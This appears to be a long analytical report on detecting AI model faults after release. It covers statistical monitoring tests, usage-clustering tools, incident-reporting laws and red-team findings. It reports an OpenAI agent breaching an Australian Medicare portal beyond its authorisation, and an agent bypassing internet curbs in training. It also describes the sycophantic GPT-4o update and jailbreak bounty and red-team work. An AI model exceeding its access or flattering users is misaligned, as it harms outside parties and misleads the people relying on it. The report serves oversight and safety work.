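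OpenAI reports a comparison of this kind in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, a test of that size can reliably detect a halving only if the worse model is flagged in at least one in 1,150 tasks. It would almost certainly miss a difference between one failure in 100,000 tasks and one in 200,000.

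The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue in conversations. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed results back into later prompts. If each user who encounters the fault does so four times in a row, 20 failures provide only as much information as five independent ones, and the comparison takes four times as long. The comparison also depends on random assignment. If the new version goes first to enthusiasts who give it harder tasks, it may fail more often even if it is no worse.

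### Looking at the results every day

A developer with a live chart of failures is unlikely to wait 9.4 days before looking at it. But if it runs the fixed-size test every day and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5%, because each test gives random variation another chance to produce a significant result. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and about 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely. Johari, Koomen and colleagues analysed this problem for website experiments in *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017).

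Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every observation. It is simplest when the developer already knows the old version's failure rate from months of use. Let λ₀ be the normal number of failures a day and λ₁ the number that would count as a fault, here 2.5 and 5. After t days and N failures, the developer calculates

L = N × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) × t = 0.69N − 2.5t

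L is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed failures at the higher rate divided by their probability at the normal rate. With a false alarm probability α of 5% and a probability β of 20% of missing the fault, the rule is:

- conclude that the new version is worse if L reaches ln((1 − β)/α), or 2.77
- conclude that it is no worse if L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or −1.56
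- otherwise keep watching

The test raises an alarm after eight failures in the first day and clears the new version after 15 hours without any. If the new version fails five times a day, the test takes a little over two days on average. A fixed-size test with the same error rates and the same knowledge of the old version takes just under four days.

Wald's test ends once it clears the new version, whereas an always-valid test can continue indefinitely, and its limit on false alarms holds however often the developer checks the results. One such test uses the likelihood ratio itself, e^L. While the new version is no worse than the old, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The developer can therefore sound the alarm when the ratio reaches 20 and have at most a 5% chance of a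 false alarm, however long the test runs. With five failures a day, the test takes about three and a half days on average to detect the fault. This is about a day longer than Wald's test takes, but the developer can keep watching and is less likely to miss the fault.

Frequent changes to frontier services can invalidate the guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated for one model provides no guarantee for its replacement. The paper proposes a protocol that keeps a single limit on false alarms across updates. Among other conditions, the operator must fix the configuration and the alarm threshold before the next question arrives. In practice, a developer should not change its definition of a serious failure after seeing which definition makes the new version look better.

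### Detecting a fault that begins later

A model can work well for weeks before a jailbreak spreads or an update to a tool causes a fault. By then, an always-valid test has weeks of good results in its total, and new failures must outweigh them before the alarm sounds. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. For daily counts, the formula is

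Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀))

where Xₜ is the number of failures on day t. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. With the rates from the example and a threshold of 5, six days might look like this:

| Day | Failures | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.42 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 7 | +2.35 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.27 | 3.17 |
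| 6 | 7 | +2.35 | 5.52 (alarm) |

At five failures a day, the total rises by an average of 0.97 a day, so it would reach 5 in about five days. The true average is closer to six because the developer updates the total only once a day. When there is no fault, false alarms are guaranteed to be at least e⁵ (about 148) days apart on average. The real interval is probably several times longer, so a developer could simulate the rule and perhaps lower the threshold.

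If the developer counts only the failures that people confirm after both reviews, which number 3.6 a day compared with a normal 1.8, the average delay rises to about seven days, plus the time for the reviews.

At full exposure, the service has 100 times as many conversations, so the developer could update the total every 14 minutes instead of every day, and detection would take about 75 minutes. But with the same threshold, the guaranteed interval between false alarms falls from 148 days to a day and a half. To restore the 148-day interval, the developer must raise the threshold to 9.6, which increases the average detection time to 2.4 hours. The earlier limit of 100 failures leaves only 1.8 hours for detection if the response takes three hours. Even a perfect check of every conversation could therefore be too slow at full exposure, unless the developer accepts more frequent false alarms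 or shortens its response.

CUSUM also depends on a stable baseline. Xie notes that prompts, users and the documents a model retrieves all change after deployment, so a departure from the old pattern may not come from a fault in the model. A news event that brings in thousands of difficult questions could increase failures in both the old and new versions. Keeping some users on the old version would help the developer distinguish this from a fault in the new one, but the developer would have to keep running both.

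### OpenAI's published alert times

A developer can act on a single event if it is serious enough, and OpenAI's alert times from October 2026 concern such events. The Tribune reports that in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a breach of an isolated training environment within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In the replay of the July incident described earlier, the alert took about 30 minutes. OpenAI was not running these monitors during the actual July evaluation, according to its statement in РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. All these times are the company's own figures and come from training and evaluation rather than public use.

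Human review of the September training run began 18 minutes after the breach, but the response took about eight times as long. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have.

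The 15 minutes in September was not a typical delay, as other cases took much longer to find. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, and that the company discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity. It adds that the monitoring had not assigned the expected severity to all the earlier cases of unauthorised outside access.

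Evidence from public use may also arrive more slowly than evidence from internal use. High-priority internal alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. OpenAI has extended the monitoring to selected outside customers, but its own reviewers do not routinely receive the cases flagged there. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, and the time to human review then depends on the customer.

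### Faults that nobody is counting

All the calculations above start with a definition of failure. If nobody has defined a measure for a fault, the developer can collect records of it for months without noticing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company noticed them during limited internal use and paused access. It then used what it had learned to build new tests and monitor whole sequences of actions. The new monitoring could detect later failures of the same kind sooner, but it was not in place when the first ones occurred.

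A developer can also measure the wrong thing. People may prefer answers that flatter them, so a worse answer can get higher ratings, as in the misleading 2025 A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions) of GPT-4o. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this error, and it makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A developer can look for faults it hasn't defined in advance by searching for unexpected patterns in usage. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in 2024. Clio has a model summarise an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, then groups similar summaries and has a model write a title and description for each group. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.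 Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so processing the new model's conversations in the invented service would cost about $244 a day at 1% exposure.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It then used Clio because it did not expect to have anticipated every risk. Staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts. Clio also found a network of automated accounts generating keywords for search engines. No single conversation in that network broke the rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have had nothing to flag.

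But Clio is poorly suited to rare faults. It finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, it also discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a fault that occurs five times a day would take ten days to reach it, even if Clio processed every conversation and put all the failures in the same group. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes this minimum and can trace results back to individual accounts, but only a small number of staff may see those results. Anthropic treats the groups as leads and does not automatically ban accounts based on them.

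Clio's privacy protection relies on instructions to models, minimum group sizes and tests, without a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, which suggests that passing the developer's own tests may not be enough. *Urania* (2025) provides a formal guarantee called differential privacy. For any two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results R, the method M must satisfy

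P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

When the privacy parameters ε and δ are small, the published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data, so it reveals little about them. Urania achieves this partly by describing groups of conversations with keywords that several conversations share. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies Urania to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, so the researchers could study what people asked for without viewing individual conversations or images.

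Differential privacy makes rare faults harder to detect. It limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data, so the result also depends little on a handful of people, and five failures among 500,000 conversations may come from only five people. Telemetry that uses differential privacy can therefore show a developer how a new feature is being adopted or misused on a large scale, but it would probably miss a rare fault.

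### Conversations the developer cannot see

Some customers require zero data retention, under which the service deletes prompts and answers after processing them. This protects confidential material but prevents the developer from connecting conversations that look harmless separately. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not normally offer this arrangement for its most capable models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and requires 30 days of storage. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic considers this storage necessary for detecting attacks spread over several requests, although it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers.

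OpenAI chose to keep zero retention available. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while the customer controls the storage. OpenAI may instead keep some customers' content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it.

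The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages from autumn 2026, with the option of keeping monitoring data in customer-controlled cloud storage. Arrangements like these may detect known kinds of misuse quickly. But if someone discovers a new kind of fault, the developer cannot simply reread old conversations to find out when it began.

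Suppose customers with such arrangements account for 40% of the new model's conversations. If the fault is equally common among all customers, the developer needs two-thirds more time to see the same number of failures. If the fault occurs only in the software these customers use, it will never appear in the developer's own records.

When a model runs on another company's cloud, that company may hold the usage records. On Azure, Microsoft stores and reviews prompts to OpenAI's models to detect abuse, though some customers can apply to change this. OpenAI may therefore depend on Microsoft to pass on what it finds. AWS makes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available only to customers who agree to share data with Anthropic, which gives Anthropic a way to see faults that those customers encounter.

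Models that run on a user's own device may send no records to anyone. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited such a model to see whether users or small developers could tell when it was wrong. They trained a classifier to separate confident correct answers from confident wrong ones, using 15 features that a user could see. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Checking the model's answers for consistency worked much better, reducing confident fabrication from 75% to 3%, but it required extra computation. A user who asks a question once has no such check, so a wrong answer may leave no record and prompt no complaint.

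## User complaints and incident reports

Users can report faults that the developer never thought to measure, and can describe what went wrong. But someone first has to notice the fault, connect it to the model and take the trouble to report it. Staff then have to distinguish that report from the complaints they receive every day when the model is working normally. People harmed by a model they have never used may not know a model was involved, so they often depend on the developer to tell them.

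### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
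| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Over the next two days | Staff monitor early usage and internal signals, including user feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | The fault is clear, and late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the first users were affected, or two days after all users were exposed. It does not separate the role of complaints from that of other signals, so detection might have taken longer with complaints alone.

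The new system prompt limited much of the harm while staff prepared the rollback. The rollback was slow because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The hypothetical service was supposed to complete its whole response in only three hours. If its traffic instead moved steadily back to the old model over 24 hours, the new model would cause about 250 serious failures during the switch, exceeding the limit of 100. A developer should therefore time a practice rollback before relying on a deadline calculated in hours.

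Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them and still flatter a well-meaning person into a bad decision.

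The A/B test looked good because the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The test was a poor check on the training because the training had partly taught the model to win the kind of approval that the test measured.

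User ratings favoured the update, while feedback after the release helped to expose its flattery. One possible reason is that users usually rate a single answer, and flattery may become irritating or worrying only after many. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good test results, and it launched the update because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

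Testers' vague unease can be enough to justify delaying an update. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 14%. Delaying an unreleased update doesn't force anyone to switch, because nobody depends on it yet. With the harm and daily cost used earlier, waiting is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 9%. A good A/B result should hardly lower the 14% if updates with this kind of fault would do as well in the test as sound ones.

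After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches for users to give direct feedback.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this one because it expected the change to be minor. Users who know when a model changed can say whether their problem started before or after the update, which should make complaints easier to investigate. But an announcement may also lead users to blame the update for ordinary bad answers, which would add false alarms to the complaints.

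### Three faults in Claude in August 2025

Anthropic took much longer to recognise a set of faults that affected fewer people at first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three errors in the systems that run Claude:

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix deployed 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
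| Corrupted text | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Error in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | Some to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are versions of Claude. The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The software picks each next word from the most likely candidates, and the third fault sometimes made it drop the most likely one. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper error.

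Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then, the first fault had been affecting users for about three weeks.

The figure of 0.8% of requests understates the first fault. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some people received many poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18%. Anthropic therefore received contradictory reports from people who believed they were using the same model.

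On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Negative reports rose sharply the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change because it seemed routine. The complaints arrived early enough in this case, but Anthropic lacked a clear way to match them with its recent changes and deployed the fix six days after the change.

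Anthropic's tests also did little to help find the problems. The company runs benchmarks and tries changes on small groups first, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. The error in choosing words was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

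Anthropic's limits on who may read conversations made the investigation harder, particularly for conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. An engineer could see a public complaint that Claude had got worse but be unable to examine the conversation behind it. Complaints sent through the product's feedback button are therefore more useful, and a company could make them easier to send without relaxing its privacy rules. Anthropic said it would build tools to investigate users' reports while protecting privacy, develop more sensitive evaluations, and run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

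### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates, from which the number of days follows:

| Change | Shipped | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
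| Repeated deletion of Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, so someone who could act knew of them soon after the first change. Most of the 34 days went into deciding what to do. The company had lowered the setting deliberately because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find and change, but most people kept the default. It restored the higher setting after more customers said they preferred it.

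The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude increasingly lacked the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the error. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning then hid the problem in most sessions when staff tried to reproduce it, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

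The third change, an instruction in the system prompt, had shown no problems in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The company immediately removed the instruction. This was the fastest correction of the three, perhaps because staff were already investigating complaints and had a test that reproduced the fault.

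Evaluations can easily miss a small drop in performance. If a model solves 70% of programming tasks before a change and 67% after it, an evaluation needs about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could easily show no drop.

Some users took their own measurements. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim she made. An analysis like this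 takes longer to produce than an ordinary complaint, but it gives engineers a specific change in behaviour to look for.

Other users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. People who feel dismissed may not bother to report the next fault. Some uses of the tool also produce few complaints. One user pointed out that a decline in quality is obvious in a conversation but can go unnoticed in automated work until several tasks later.

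Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, run broad evaluations for every change to its system prompt, and gradually introduce changes that might reduce intelligence. It had already promised better evaluations after the faults of 2025, which were in the systems that run the model. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that those systems were working properly, but it was less prepared for faults in the product built around the model.

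### When complaints stand out

The difference between 0.8% of requests and almost all users goes a long way towards explaining why Anthropic took weeks and OpenAI took days. Let f be the share of conversations that a fault affects, and k the number of times more likely a user is to complain about an affected conversation than about an ordinary one. Then

relative increase in complaints = f × (k − 1)

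If k is 5, complaints increase as follows:

| Conversations affected | Increase in complaints |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 16% | 64% |
| 100% | 400% |

Suppose daily complaints normally vary by about 10% for other reasons. An increase of 64% would stand out on the first day. To detect an increase of 3.2% with the same error rates as before, the developer would need about 77 days of counts. The value of k is invented, and it would be higher for a more unpleasant fault. But the formula does predict the difficulty Anthropic had with the early reports, given a fault affecting 0.8% of requests. The sequential tests described earlier could shorten the wait somewhat if the normal level of complaints is stable.

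Developers can also divide complaints by product, model version and server group. If Anthropic could have counted complaints separately for the misrouted requests, f would have been 100% in that group. Dividing complaints this way requires a record of which systems handled each conversation, which a post on a public forum does not include.

For a rare, serious failure, the content of complaints is more informative than their number. In the invented service, suppose users complain about one in 1,000 ordinary conversations and half of all serious failures. At full exposure, the 500 daily failures produce 250 complaints, adding only 0.5% to the 50,000 ordinary ones. But complaints about serious failures probably look different from those about dull answers. Staff who read 200 randomly chosen complaints a day would find an average of one about a serious failure. Software that puts the most alarming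 complaints first could find one within minutes.

Many people never complain, even about serious failures. If one in 50 failures leads to a complaint, the first complaint arrives after 50 failures on average, and there is a 13% chance that none has arrived after 100. These numbers are the same at any level of exposure, and reading complaints faster does not shorten the wait for the first one. A developer with a limit of 100 failures should therefore not rely on complaints alone.

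Sycophancy may also be harder to detect through complaints, because the people most likely to be harmed by a model that agrees with everything are perhaps those who most enjoy the agreement. OpenAI learned of the fault because so many other people disliked it.

When changes overlap, developers take longer to find the cause of complaints they have already noticed. OpenAI had one recent update to suspect and an earlier version to restore. In the Claude Code case, at least one of the three changes was affecting users for almost all of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. When Anthropic reversed the first change on 7 April, the second was still causing problems, so continuing complaints could have suggested that the reversal had failed. Leaving a few days between changes can make the cause easier to find, but it slows down improvements, including fixes.

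In September 2025, Anthropic could not reproduce the word-choice error in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the suspected change in that model as a precaution. This makes sense when the suspected change is known and reversing it does users little harm.

### Harm to people outside the service

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Australian government portal mentioned earlier, which provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the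 portal's server carry out its instructions. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file.

The Medicare portal breached by an OpenAI agent held aggregated statistics, not individual claims or medical histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The breach still shows how badly complaints work for outsiders. Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, did not use the agent and had not noticed the intrusion, so it could not have reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

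On the dates that Information Age gives, in Australian time, the delays were:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI had recorded the incident, by 12 August | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's staff saw it on 11 September | about 1.5 days |
| From then until they confirmed the weakness on 15 September | about 4 days |

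OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for public tips about security weaknesses, and staff found the email during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The 29 days between discovery and notification were the easiest delay to avoid. Services Australia confirmed in September that the weakness existed, so other attackers could presumably have used it while OpenAI was investigating. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give the affected agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A warning is far less disruptive than a rollback and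 the recipient can check it, so a developer can reasonably send one on much weaker evidence.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the company's response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to inform others even when it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they tried to contact technical counterparts instead of ministers, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

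Kwon said real-time monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the intrusion or with its detection, but either would be a large improvement on June. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Searches like these can find harm that no outsider has reported, but only in records the company has kept.

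### When the law requires a report

Several laws and codes now set deadlines for telling authorities about serious incidents. They differ in what counts as an incident and in when the period begins:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | The period begins when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
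| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with binding rules | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

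California's reporting periods come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). In both states, the 24-hour reports go to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, and the 24-hour period also begins when the developer discovers the danger.

In the EU, companies have 2 days after becoming aware of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to make a first report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and up to 15 days for some other incidents. They then provide updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious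 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The binding EU rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later, on the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

New York's wording gives companies less time to investigate before the first report. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains. If a company has good reason to believe on day 3 that an incident has happened but confirms it only on day 20, New York would require a report by day 6 and California by day 35.

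None of these deadlines shortens the time a company takes to discover an incident. If they had applied to the Medicare case and started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule, by 17 August under the EU period for cybersecurity breaches, or by 27 August under California's general rule. 15 August is 26 days before OpenAI sent its email, but 57 days after the intrusion. A deadline that starts at discovery could even discourage a company from looking for incidents, since it does not have to report those it has not found.

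The Californian law would probably not have covered the Medicare case at all. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
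- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The published accounts of the Medicare breach mention no injuries and no deception of this kind. The sycophantic GPT-4o and the faults in Claude would also fall outside the definition unless their consequences were far worse than the companies described. SB 53 therefore sets no reporting deadline for most faults that lead to a rollback.

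A report to a regulator may also take time to reach others who could use it. New York's state office may pass reports to other government bodies, but the law sets no deadline for doing so. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws. This protects sensitive details, but another developer whose model has the same fault may not learn of it. Starting in 2028, New York's office will produce annual reports of anonymised, aggregated incident data, which may inform future releases but will come much too late for a rollback.

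Some other duties could help companies discover incidents sooner. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and requires California to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. The EU Code asks companies to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties clear ways to report them. Outsiders can use these channels only after they connect the harm with a model, and Services Australia had not made that connection before OpenAI's email.

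Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies should also document relevant information in advance, because information about an incident's causes may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they become aware of it. OpenAI could still examine the June intrusion in August because it had records of its own training and evaluation runs.

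## Red-team findings after release

Red-team findings can reveal a fault before it harms anyone. They often arrive within days of a release, and a developer can sometimes confirm one in an afternoon. A finding alone gives little indication of how much harm the fault will cause, and this limitation was central to the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Where findings come from

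A developer's testers keep looking for faults after a launch, but outsiders soon put in far more hours. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* puts the figure at 1,000. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

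A clean red-team result before release doesn't rule out findings soon after it. By the same arithmetic as for rare failures, 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 2,000 outsiders who each spend five hours on the model in its first week might find ten. Ten is probably too many, because most outsiders are less skilled than hired testers.

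Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a bug bounty with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks that got past the company's protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester would need about 50 hours to find a good one, which makes the top reward about $520 an hour.

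The estimate matches the results of a public challenge on an earlier version of the safeguards. Of the 339 participants who got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Partial bypasses were therefore far more common than complete ones. A bounty that pays more for universal jailbreaks gives testers little reason to report partial ones, so the developer may first hear of those from a public post or a partner company.

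Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A jailbreak found this way may already have buyers, so the developer has less time to respond than after a private report.

### From claim to decision

After receiving a claim, the developer tries to reproduce it, compares the result with what people can already do using other tools, and grades its severity. It then reduces the harm and retests the repaired system. Many claims fail at one of the early steps.

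Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had bypassed its restrictions, and published screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the screenshots and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

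One failed attempt to reproduce a red-team finding is weak evidence against it, because a model's answers vary. If a technique works in 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time, and the developer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. When retesting after a repair, the developer needs about 300 attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that the repair lets through fewer than 1% of attempts.

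It is hard to judge how much a jailbroken model gives an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. A model that explains something from a school textbook has given an attacker nothing new, even if its safeguards should have blocked the answer. But the person who reports a jailbreak usually demonstrates it on a few examples, so the developer must also judge what else the technique could get the model to produce.

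### What a finding leaves open

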